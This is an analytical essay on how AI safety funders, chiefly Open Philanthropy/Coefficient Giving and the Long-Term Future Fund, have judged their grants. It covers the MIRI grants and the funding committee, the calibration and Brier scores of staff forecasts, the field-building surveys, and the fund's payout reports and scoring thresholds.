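The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as interested in AI safety, rated highly by at least one of its close advisors, and generally regarded as outstanding in the machine learning community. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

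Open Philanthropy's advisors were still sceptical on balance, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Under this hits-based reasoning, one excellent researcher's enthusiasm may matter more than several lukewarm opinions.

How much the favourable review of MIRI's logical induction work should matter depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked. A funder that shows even an ordinary result to enough strong researchers will eventually find one who loves it. Open Philanthropy didn't report how many others had read the work or what they thought. It said it would not normally make a comparable grant to a lab on the basis of one such review, and that it was adding the review to the other points in MIRI's favour from 2016.

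Open Philanthropy's second reason, unrelated to MIRI's progress, was that a large grant to MIRI would stand out less by late 2017. In 2016 it had worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made few grants in AI safety. It had since made several more.

Dewey had published his own estimate earlier in 2017, giving about a 10 percent chance that MIRI's work on the theory of reliable agents, if it matured, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. He thought this was enough to justify some support, partly because other funders were likely to neglect the work. But he also thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the approach was promising, and he was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

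The 2017 grant's three-year term also made the promised reassessment less likely. Open Philanthropy had planned it for about 2018, but had no renewal decision to make that year.

### Grants by committee

Open Philanthropy used a new method to set the size of its next two grants to the institute. From 2019, a small committee of its staff and trusted outside advisors decided how to divide money among several of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community. The members read material from each organisation, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to split a fixed budget, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

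Open Philanthropy chose to average committee members' votes, rather than decide by majority or consensus, to leave room for individual judgement. If four members voted to give an organisation $5 million and a fifth voted to give it nothing, it would get $4 million. A sceptic could make a grant smaller, but under simple averaging an organisation would lose all its funding only if every member voted for zero. This suits a hits-based funder, since one enthusiast can keep an unpopular project funded, but it makes it hard for the committee to end a grant.

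Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains why the funder needed a new system. Open Philanthropy had struggled to understand these grantees' strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to provide what it considered sufficient oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It also believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were. Donors who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did should probably have taken this as a warning.

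The committee gave MIRI $2,652,500 in 2019, including an addition that November. In 2020 it gave $7,703,750, the largest grant MIRI had received until then. With the rest of the 2019 money, that made $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget, according to MIRI (2020). Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had partnered with Open Philanthropy, was originally going to provide about $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership, and other funders covered his share.

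Neither grant page contains a new assessment of the research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its past write-ups, and it repeated the sentence almost word for word in 2020. Neither page lists the individual votes, and outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the committee discussed MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022 and passed its work to two grantmaking teams.

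### Whether MIRI met the conditions

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the in-depth reassessment it had planned for 2018. Nor does it appear to have said which of its three conditions MIRI had met, and public sources allow only a rough answer to that question.

The favourable review of logical induction partly met the first condition. It was good evidence that the mathematics was strong but weaker evidence that the work would make AI safer, and the advisors remained unconvinced.

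MIRI probably did not meet the second condition. None of the later grant pages mentions results from the machine learning agenda, and MIRI soon had other priorities. In 2017 it began new research directions that it hoped would lead to AI that was easier to align. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes the part that most excited Soares as a search for foundations that did not rely on the usual kind of machine learning, which was almost the opposite of what Open Philanthropy had hoped to see.

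MIRI also kept most of the new work private because it feared that publishing could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate, but by 2019 outsiders could not read most of the research, so repeating the 2016 review would have been much harder. The committee may have seen private material, but neither grant page mentions any.

The third condition is impossible to check without knowing what Open Philanthropy would have counted as meeting it. MIRI was still training people and publishing some research, which may have been enough.

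### MIRI changes direction

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on its new research but disappointment with the concrete results. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI about two months later. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

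Soares did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. The project was stopped partly because progress was slow. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) had explained that its senior staff expected advanced AI sooner than before, and Soares thought that work this slow was not worth continuing when there was a deadline. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began looking for new ideas.

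MIRI made this decision itself, when it was still due to receive more than a year of Open Philanthropy's funding. Because the grant was for general support, MIRI was free to spend the rest on looking for a new plan. A grant restricted to the 2017 research might have given MIRI's staff a reason to continue work they no longer believed in.

The 2016 reviewers assessed Agent Foundations. The project that failed came later and they never saw it, so its failure does not prove that they were right. Agent Foundations continued on a smaller scale, and MIRI considered some of it to be among its most interesting public work of 2020.

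MIRI scaled back its alignment research from late 2020 and turned to public communication and policy in 2023. MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now argues that governments should halt the development of the most advanced AI. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) described this as parting ways so that the researchers could continue independently. But Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of work for over a month.

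People at MIRI have disagreed about how to judge its work. One contributor to its 2024 strategy update added a dissenting note, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that it should do more experimental work. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said, as a personal view, that Agent Foundations had been a clear success at the time because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of AI agents. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

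That last judgement could be correct even though the project failed. But MIRI has not published the odds it gave the project at the start, so outsiders have little evidence beyond the confidence of people who worked there. MIRI's forecasts for the 2016 reviews are much easier to check and were reasonably good, but MIRI was predicting how reviewers would react, not whether the research would succeed.

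### Funding since 2020

The 2020 grant seems to have been Open Philanthropy's last general support for MIRI. In November 2020, Open Philanthropy gave another $50,000 through MIRI, but that money was for AI Impacts, a project that studies strategic questions about AI, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020). MIRI's 2024 account of its finances mentions major support from 2020 and 2021 but no later grant from Open Philanthropy.

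Open Philanthropy may have refused to renew MIRI's funding, or MIRI may never have asked for a renewal. MIRI had cut its research spending and built up large reserves, which it expected to total $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. It did not hold a fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

MIRI is now in a strong financial position. Its December 2025 fundraiser raised a little over half of its $6 million target, with $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In early 2026, MIRI received another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says the new money roughly tripled its reserves.

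Moskovitz is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and his gift was larger than any of Coefficient's four grants to MIRI. MIRI credited him personally in its announcement and didn't mention Coefficient, so it is unclear whether Coefficient's staff had any part in the decision. The money mostly supports a different kind of work from the research that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016.

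## Open Philanthropy's scored predictions and field surveys

The FLI and MIRI reviews each covered a single grantee, but Open Philanthropy has also tried two ways of learning from many grants at once. Its staff write down forecasts about the grants they recommend and later check whether the forecasts were right. Its field-building team has also twice surveyed people working on AI and other large risks about what led them to that work.

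### How staff make and check forecasts

Open Philanthropy staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, too late for the FLI grant, according to the organization's *Internal Forecasts*. The internal write-up for each grant has an optional section where the investigator can enter predictions, each with a probability and a date. Write-ups contain roughly three to eight predictions each. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) gives examples, including one investigator's 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Another investigator put a 75 percent chance on a trusted expert thinking a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

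If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator marks each prediction true or false during the renewal investigation, when they are already gathering information about the grantee. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy asks the investigator to mark the predictions once their dates have passed. Investigators can then see how accurate their forecasts have been.

Open Philanthropy judges forecasts by their calibration and their Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score measures how far forecasts were from what happened, so lower scores are better. It is the average of the squared differences between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

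Suppose an investigator made three forecasts about the lab that wanted to detect deception in language models.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab hires two researchers within six months | 0.8 | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| It publishes at a major conference within a year | 0.6 | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| An AI company uses its method within two years | 0.3 | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

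The Brier score is the average of the last column, about 0.16. Answering 50 percent to everything would have scored 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Good calibration alone is of little use. If half of all predictions come true, someone who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, but their predictions don't help distinguish promising grants from weak ones. Forecasters use the term "resolution" for the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution.

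### The 2022 results

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 382 as true and 361 as false, and had left 115 unassessed, for example because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long. The remaining 487 were overdue, mainly because staff wait for a grant renewal before marking them.

Open Philanthropy published the counts for each band of confidence, which give the following percentages.

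| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto concluded that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated, except above 90 percent, where it was overconfident. Only eight predictions were in that range, and three of them failed. Bad luck is still an unlikely explanation, because if each prediction had a 95 percent chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1 percent of the time.

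A reader of Open Philanthropy's forum copy of the analysis pointed out that the small errors at both ends of the scale were also in the direction of overconfidence. Prieto then fitted a straight line through the ten bands and found that its slope was probably a little below 1, meaning that outcomes varied somewhat less than forecasts. He took this as stronger evidence of general overconfidence.

The overall Brier score was 0.217, only modestly better than the 0.25 for always predicting 50 percent. Calibration was good, so the weakness was resolution, or how well the predictions separated events that happened from those that didn't. This weakness was clearest between 50 and 80 percent, where staff made 324 of the 743 scored predictions. Events in the three bands within that range came true 64, 66 and 69 percent of the time, so approvers learned almost nothing from whether an investigator wrote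 55 or 75 percent.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal guide to forecasting, suspected that people can be well calibrated just by knowing the limits of their knowledge, but need to do research to get good resolution. Investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto was unsure whether spending longer would be worth it.

For comparison, untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.15. Both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's staff and could update their forecasts, which the staff did not do. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, slides for a June 2022 workshop, Prieto (2022) added that the organisation did not seem to be getting more accurate.

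Surprisingly, longer forecasts were about as accurate as shorter ones. Prieto suggested that investigators, who choose their own questions, may avoid long-range ones that look too hard. About half of the predictions covered two years or less, and only 13 percent covered four years or more. The analysis therefore provides little evidence on whether staff can foresee the long-run effects of research, which matter most for AI safety.

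Prieto also acknowledged that the person who makes a prediction usually scores it too, and might unconsciously choose easy questions or resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. Self-scoring is hard to avoid, because outsiders would need confidential information about the grant and might annoy the grantee by asking for it. Prieto noted too that the scored predictions are not a random sample, since more than a third of those that had come due had not yet been scored.

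The biggest limitation for AI safety is that the results combine everything Open Philanthropy funded, including farm animal welfare and global health. A quarter of its focus areas scored no better than chance, but Prieto's text doesn't include a separate score for AI grants. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an update since 2022, so the results predate most of its spending on AI.

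### Why a good score does not mean good grants

Even a perfect Brier score would not show that the grants were worth making. A funder could predict with 99 percent confidence that a grantee will hold four workshops, and be right every time, even if the workshops change nothing. Some of the predictions are also about the funder's own future opinions. For example, one investigator gave an 80 percent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant.

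Prieto noted in his slides that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance, and the Brier score counts every prediction equally. This is especially awkward for hits-based giving. In the earlier example of two funds, a 5 percent chance of a big success made a grant well worth its cost, while a 2 percent chance did not. If the true chance is 5 percent, an investigator who says 5 percent will average a Brier score of 0.0475, and one who says 2 percent will average 0.0484. The scores differ by only 0.0009, even though the second investigator's error would lead a funder to reject a good grant.

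Predictions about milestones also don't measure whether the grant made the difference. If a lab publishes its paper on time as predicted, the forecast was right, even if the lab would have published it without the money. And because staff record outcomes only for grants they made, they can't tell from these predictions whether they turned down better ones.

Prieto said he was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. Only 2 percent of the predictions were about something bad happening, too few to test whether staff were too optimistic about their grantees. Investigators might find it more useful to estimate the odds that a project will collapse than to predict the number of new hires.

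The numerical forecasts leave a clearer record than verbal ones would. Muehlhauser pointed out in an internal guide that "seems likely" could mean 55 percent or 90 percent. But when a reader asked how the forecasts affected funding decisions, Prieto wasn't sure, though he thought decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among several. Some of his colleagues doubted that writing forecasts was worthwhile.

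### The 2020 survey

Field-building grants are in one way easier to assess than research grants, because a funder can ask people what brought them into the field. Open Philanthropy did this between September and November 2020, when it surveyed people who did, or were interested in, what it called longtermist priority work. This meant work its staff considered important for the long-term future, mainly on AI risk, biosecurity, and expanding the effective altruism community. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the aim was to make better grants to support such people and increase their number.

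Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people with especially promising careers. The rough test was whether the adviser would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being barred from the field. The staff also wanted people who had become promising since mid-2017, so that the answers would reflect recent programmes. They invited 242 people to take a survey and offered each $200. Of these, 217 replied, a high response rate for a survey that probably took about three hours.

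The staff, as Open Philanthropy described, collected respondents' views on what had helped them in several ways:

- Respondents first listed anything since their teens that had increased their expected positive impact, including people, books and personality traits, and picked the four most important.
- They then rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". The staff converted these ratings to points, with 1 for slight help, 3 for help, 10 for a lot of help, and the same numbers with a minus sign for hindrance.
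- Finally, they named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

The staff also counted how many respondents mentioned each item anywhere in their first set of answers.

Open Philanthropy then weighted the answers by how valuable it thought each respondent's career would be. The weights came from several advisers, including the committee that had set the size of MIRI's grants. One adviser gave all 217 respondents an initial weight, the others changed the weights they disagreed with, and the staff averaged the results. Most respondents had weights below 100, but a few had much higher ones.

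### What the respondents credited

Among the 34 listed items, organisations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit, written works 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion sites 10 to 20 percent. The most consistent high scorers included 80,000 Hours (a career advice organisation), the Centre for Effective Altruism, university and local groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. University groups earned about 70 percent of the credit that went to groups, and groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned around half of it.

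Before the survey, the staff had thought a few efforts might be over 100 times as important as the rest. The highest-scoring item received about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring one, and none received more than 10 percent of the total. Rose concluded that impact was spread more evenly than they had expected.

The scoring probably exaggerated this evenness. A programme that completely changed someone's career could earn at most ten times as many points from that person as one that helped slightly. The other measures also limited how much credit one person could give. The staff didn't adjust for each programme's cost, which a funder needs to know when deciding where to put its next dollar.

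The weights changed some results a lot. OpenAI did much better with them than without, because its employees, several of whom soon left to found Anthropic, tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Anyone who thought working at OpenAI made the world more dangerous would interpret the same answers very differently.

Rose said that the published report included no changes to grantmaking policy, and that the funder treated the survey as one kind of evidence among many. The closest thing to a funding recommendation was a suggestion that there might be room for much more impact at universities such as Princeton and MIT. Open Philanthropy published only the top ten scores on each main measure, partly because it worried that readers would judge low-scoring organisations too harshly. The public results therefore omit the programmes that a sceptical donor would most want to know about.

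### Memory, loyalty and missing people

The survey relied on people's recollections of their own lives, often several years after the events. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Rose thought most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. People may give a programme too much credit because it makes a good story, or forget a conversation that mattered more.

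The staff also suspected that some respondents who were asked whether an organisation had helped them answered whether they liked it instead. Open Philanthropy's own ranking seemed to depend heavily on how the question was asked. It came first or second when respondents saw it on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences themselves. The survey wasn't anonymous, and many respondents worked in a field where Open Philanthropy was the main funder. Rose's team recommended mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's high ranking.

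About a fifth of a sample of 50 respondents contradicted themselves. They named an organisation, work or discussion site among their four most important influences of any kind. Then, when choosing their top three from the list, they left it out and picked something they hadn't named among the four.

Open Philanthropy and its advisers also chose the sample, and some of those advisers worked at organisations on the list. Programmes whose alumni they already knew were more likely to get credit, so programmes that brought in good people from outside this network would look weaker than they were.

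The survey's most serious gap is that it covered almost only successes. Suppose one summer course takes 20 students and another takes 400, and eight from each end up in the field and answer the survey. If all of them credit their course, the two courses look equally good, although the first had a success rate of 40 percent and the second 2 percent. The second course may also have put some of its other 392 students off the field. Respondents rarely reported that anything had hindered them, as one would expect in a survey of people who stayed.

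### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that 60 percent of respondents, who were not shown a list, named a programme or organisation funded by Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team among their four most important influences. Bergal works on that team, which makes most of Coefficient Giving's field-building grants.

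| Influence | Named in the top four, of 329 |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 (25%) |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 (20%) |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 (12%) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 (11%) |
| MATS, then called SERI MATS | 6 (2%) |

This is reasonable evidence that the programmes reached people who later worked on these risks, but much weaker evidence that 60 percent of them would otherwise have done something else. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also credited personal grants, several people's advice, and the funders who provided Apollo's starting capital.

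Bergal warned that the team had found some respondents through field-building organisations, and that respondents may have thought of Coefficient-funded programmes because Coefficient was asking. She said the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but did not explain how. Other organisations have since used the headline figure to argue for more field-building. 80,000 Hours, which is a Coefficient grantee and one of the organisations respondents named most often, cites it as "over 60%" in *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

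The low figure for MATS, Coefficient's favourite example of a hit, shows how late this kind of evidence arrives. The 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before MATS had grown to its present size, so a funder relying on it to choose its next big programme might have overlooked MATS.

Bergal used the survey results to argue that more people should start field-building projects, and she reported that her team gave away over $150 million in 2025. She did not name any grant the team expanded or ended because of the survey.

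### How Coefficient Giving measures results now

In its annual update published in 2025, Open Philanthropy said that its grantmakers still make and track predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve. In a rare public assessment of its technical AI safety grants as a whole, it also wrote that it had been too slow to increase this spending, partly because of "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending" and partly because it had struggled to hire senior staff.

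Open Philanthropy did not say which grants had disappointed it or how it had measured the returns, but it said it had failed to adjust quickly enough as AI progress changed what technical research could achieve. This is a good reason not to rely too much on old results. Research that was hard to test on 2018 models might be much easier to test on 2025 models, so a poor record for early grants doesn't necessarily mean later ones will do badly.

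Coefficient Giving then more than tripled its technical AI safety giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its 2026 letter explains that better models had made experiments more practical, and that the main obstacle had shifted from a shortage of good research directions to a shortage of money and talent. The letter cites examples like MATS as evidence of past results and does not describe a method for measuring what the AI grants achieved.

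Once their predictions come due, the new grants could provide enough data for a separate AI safety result, which the 2022 analysis lacked. Coefficient made more than 200 technical grants in 2025. If investigators still write at least three predictions for each, there will be over 600, nearly as many as Prieto had scored for the whole organisation.

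## The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports

Coefficient Giving does not publish its forecasts or most of its reasons for making grants. For several years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made far smaller grants, did publish its reasons. Anyone can still read why one of its managers backed a graduate student in 2019 and what bothered him about the student's research, but it is much harder to find out what came of a grant.

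### The long explanations of 2018 and 2019

At first, the fund told donors very little. Its first manager was Nick Beckstead, who had also led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. A contributor to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, complained in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018) that Beckstead had not updated donors, though the managers of two sister funds had. A new team took over later that year and began writing long payout reports.

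EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) explains 21 grants worth $875,150. Most went to individuals, in amounts between $10,000 and $70,000, and MIRI received $50,000. Few funders publish anything about grants they did not make, but this report also lists two, worth $48,000 together. The fund's managers had recommended both, but the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve each payment, had not approved them. Private donors paid for them instead.

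The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the explanation for it, and managers with little time wrote short ones. Matt Wage wrote two sentences about a $40,000 grant for AI strategy research. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote much longer explanations and said he had tried to give his real reasons, even when he could have found others that were easier to defend in public.

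One of Habryka's entries covers a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student, to spend more time on alignment. Turner was working on impact measures, which are meant to let an AI system pursue a goal without large side effects. For example, a system told to make paperclips should make a few thousand and stop, rather than turn everything it can reach into paperclips. Turner's method penalised a system for actions that changed its ability to pursue other goals.

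Habryka liked that Turner had publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, started on open problems before he had finished reading, and asked for criticism early. But Habryka thought impact measures were "very unlikely" to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, and various researchers he had talked to agreed. He recommended the grant because other people he trusted were excited about the work, and wrote that he would otherwise probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

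This gives a later reviewer a good record of the reasons and doubts, but a weaker one of the expected results. Turner hoped to write publishable material for his thesis and to think deeply about parts of MIRI's machine learning agenda. Habryka did not say how likely Turner was to do either, or what outcome would have made him regret the grant.

The $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis, to study machine learning and AI safety before a doctorate, would have been easier to check. Lummis planned to start a public index of AI safety papers, for example, and anyone could have looked a year later to see whether it existed. Habryka was less confident in this grant than in any other he recommended that round, but accepted less scrutiny because it was the smallest. He also briefly wrote that he was happy with an earlier grant to Lummis, for running an AI safety event, after hearing positive testimonials.

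Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended three $30,000 grants to independent researchers and wrote that researchers at MIRI would assess their work. The fund does not appear to have published those assessments. They would have been especially useful because Zhu gave thin reasons for the grants. He found the research directions promising and said he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to each of the three recipients, one of whom had founded a company with him.

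### Review when a grantee reapplies

In the April 2019 round, the fund also gave another $50,000 to Ought, a nonprofit that tried to put ideas from alignment research to practical use and had received a grant in the previous round. Wage wrote that the reasoning was "largely the same" and reprinted the earlier explanation that Ought had an interesting approach and a strong team, though it was limited more by staff than by money. His one new reason was that Ought wanted to rely less on the two sources that provided almost all its funding.

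Wage mentioned nothing that Ought had done since the first grant. Only a few months had passed, so there may have been little to mention. But donors could not learn from the renewal whether the first grant had been a good idea.

When Habryka posted the report on the EA Forum, a reader asked how the fund planned to follow up and what success would look like for each grant. Habryka replied that he would like to do follow-ups, but the managers were short of time and a solid follow-up needed continuous engagement. He said the fund might one day employ someone half-time for this and other tasks. Until then, he would review a past grant in detail when the grantee applied again. He expected many to reapply, and thought he would review grants better when there were real stakes.

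This is a sensible way to use fund managers' time. A manager deciding whether to spend another $30,000 has good reason to read the earlier work, and the applicant has good reason to supply it. But nobody reviews the grantees who never come back, and they are probably not typical. Some will have failed and see no point in asking again. Others will have found jobs at AI companies or larger funders, and may be among the fund's best results. Organisers of one-off workshops often have no reason to reapply.

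For example, Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 in the same round to research AI forecasting while she looked for the right place to work. Habryka wrote that if she asked for more money for solo research in six months, he would want to spend significantly more time reading her work. If the grant went as he hoped, she would have found a job by then, and there would be no new application to prompt a review.

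The payout report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) includes a renewal in which a manager, Adam Gleave, did weigh past results. Joe Collman had received grants in 2019 and 2020 to study ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One of these is debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Gleave credited Collman with finding a new problem in debate. He thought another of Collman's ideas looked promising but could not assess it fully because Collman had not yet written it up in detail.

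Gleave said he would normally want a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was high-risk, and recommended $35,000. He warned that concrete output would count for more in any future renewal, but did not say how much would be enough. By mid-2023 he had left the fund, so someone else would have had to apply that standard.

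Turner reapplied several times, which let Habryka look back over four years of Turner's work. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes Habryka's explanation of a new $220,000 grant to Turner. Habryka still disagreed strongly with the directions Turner chose, but thought the grants to him were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Habryka had thought Turner's approach fruitless, but it produced more insight than he expected, and he especially wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong.

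This verdict is more informative than most praise from a funder because readers can compare it with the doubts Habryka recorded in 2019. But he said he had no space or time to explain in depth how Turner's research had changed his mind, and an outsider would need that explanation to check the verdict. He listed three earlier individual grants, only one of which had a public explanation, and left out the 2019 grant.

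### More grants, fewer explanations

Asya Bergal, now at Coefficient Giving, chaired the LTFF from February 2021. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal 2023), she described how quickly the fund had grown. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million.

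Bergal had encouraged this growth by accepting applications at any time instead of in three fixed rounds a year. Most managers had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week. If the nine managers in mid-2023 had each worked five hours a week all year, they would have had about two and a half hours per application, with no time set aside for public writing.

Bergal stopped requiring detailed payout reports, and the fund switched to its public database. She hoped that managers would still publish reports on their own, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without her encouragement. The database leaves out what managers expected or worried about when they made a grant.

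The fund also stopped requiring grantees to appear in its public reports. EA Funds told applicants in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* (2021) that it could make anonymous grants without public reporting. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. These grants came to $1.41 million, or 11 percent of the funding the managers recommended.

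Bergal saw both changes as tradeoffs between adding to public knowledge and making more good grants. She had always thought the grants mattered more for the LTFF, and believed that optional reporting had brought in better opportunities. She still thought it was a pity that the fund had published so few payout reports, and accepted that others might disagree with the tradeoff.

Her argument has some force, since explaining a $10,000 grant takes time away from the next applicant, and applicants were already waiting a median of 29 days for a decision. But a commenter on her post pointed out that the LTFF was unusually ill-suited to secret grants. Open Philanthropy's main donors can find out about its unpublished grants, but the LTFF raised money from the public, so its unreported grants were hidden from many of the donors who funded them.

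A former manager also raised the concern that busy part-time managers relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions. Applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. The former manager had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. Publishing the reasons for grants at least lets people outside those circles question them.

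One of Bergal's colleagues replied that the fund still looked fairly transparent compared with Longview and Open Philanthropy, but conceded that those funders may need less transparency because they raise less money from the public.

Bergal's argument also depends on the extra grants being good. She had no particular reason to think their quality had declined, but without systematic follow-up the fund might not have noticed a decline. She named seven grantees or projects that she considered great, including MATS and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, and did not name any that had failed.

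The LTFF resumed publishing some reports because it needed donations. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022, and in 2023 the LTFF tried to become more independent of it. As a temporary measure, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Bergal expected the fund to publish reports somewhat more often as it did more of its own fundraising.

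### Scores and a moving threshold

In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023), part of the same appeal to donors, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh explained how the fund chose its grants. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold.

Suppose three managers gave an application scores of 4, 2.5 and 2, for an average of 2.83. Whether it was funded would depend on when the applicant applied.

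| Period | Threshold | Decision on a 2.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | Fund |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Fund |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Reject |

The fund raised its threshold because money became scarce after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to this kind of work. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the fund would have rejected 28 percent of its earlier 2022 grants under the new threshold.

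The scores are less useful for evaluating past grants than Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Managers used them mainly to judge whether an application would clear the threshold, and scored obvious cases less precisely. A grant that scored 4.5 was therefore not necessarily better value than one that scored 4, and the scores were not predictions that a reviewer could later mark true or false.

The fund could have checked whether the weakest 28 percent of its early 2022 grants turned out worse than the rest, or what became of applicants who narrowly missed the threshold. If the weakest grantees and the applicants who narrowly missed did equally well, the managers' judgement near the threshold was probably adding little. The fund does not appear to have published such a comparison.

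Zhang and Parikh also invented examples, based on real applications, to show what the fund would support with different budgets. One was an $85,000 grant to a computer science graduate who had already received money to learn about machine learning safety, "without substantial results", and now wanted to switch to agent foundations. The fund would have made this grant under the threshold it used before November 2022. So a disappointing first grant did not necessarily rule out a second, and the decision could depend on how much money the fund had.

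### Outcomes in the later reports

The reports from 2023 and 2024 contain more information about results. Zhang's notes on a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold, a forecasting site, include his reasons from March 2022, a later assessment and an addendum from June 2023. He had backed the founders as a team more than their product, and they had performed at or moderately above his expectations. But he had become more confused about the grant's value, partly because $200,000 was worth more to the fund after FTX's money disappeared, a loss he could hardly have foreseen in March 2022.

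The payout report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers 141 grants worth $5.36 million. It discusses six at length, with a warning that these are probably not typical. Two of the six entries have a separate note on outcomes.

One of these was a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer for computing power. He wanted to know whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. He published a paper and a benchmark, and found that they do not naturally do so. The other was $40,000 for two researchers to turn work on steering language models into conference publications. They had released two preprints, but Zhang thought no conference or journal had yet published either. Comparing plan and result in this way takes only a sentence.

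The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang had the impression that this research, together with similar work at Anthropic, was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023.

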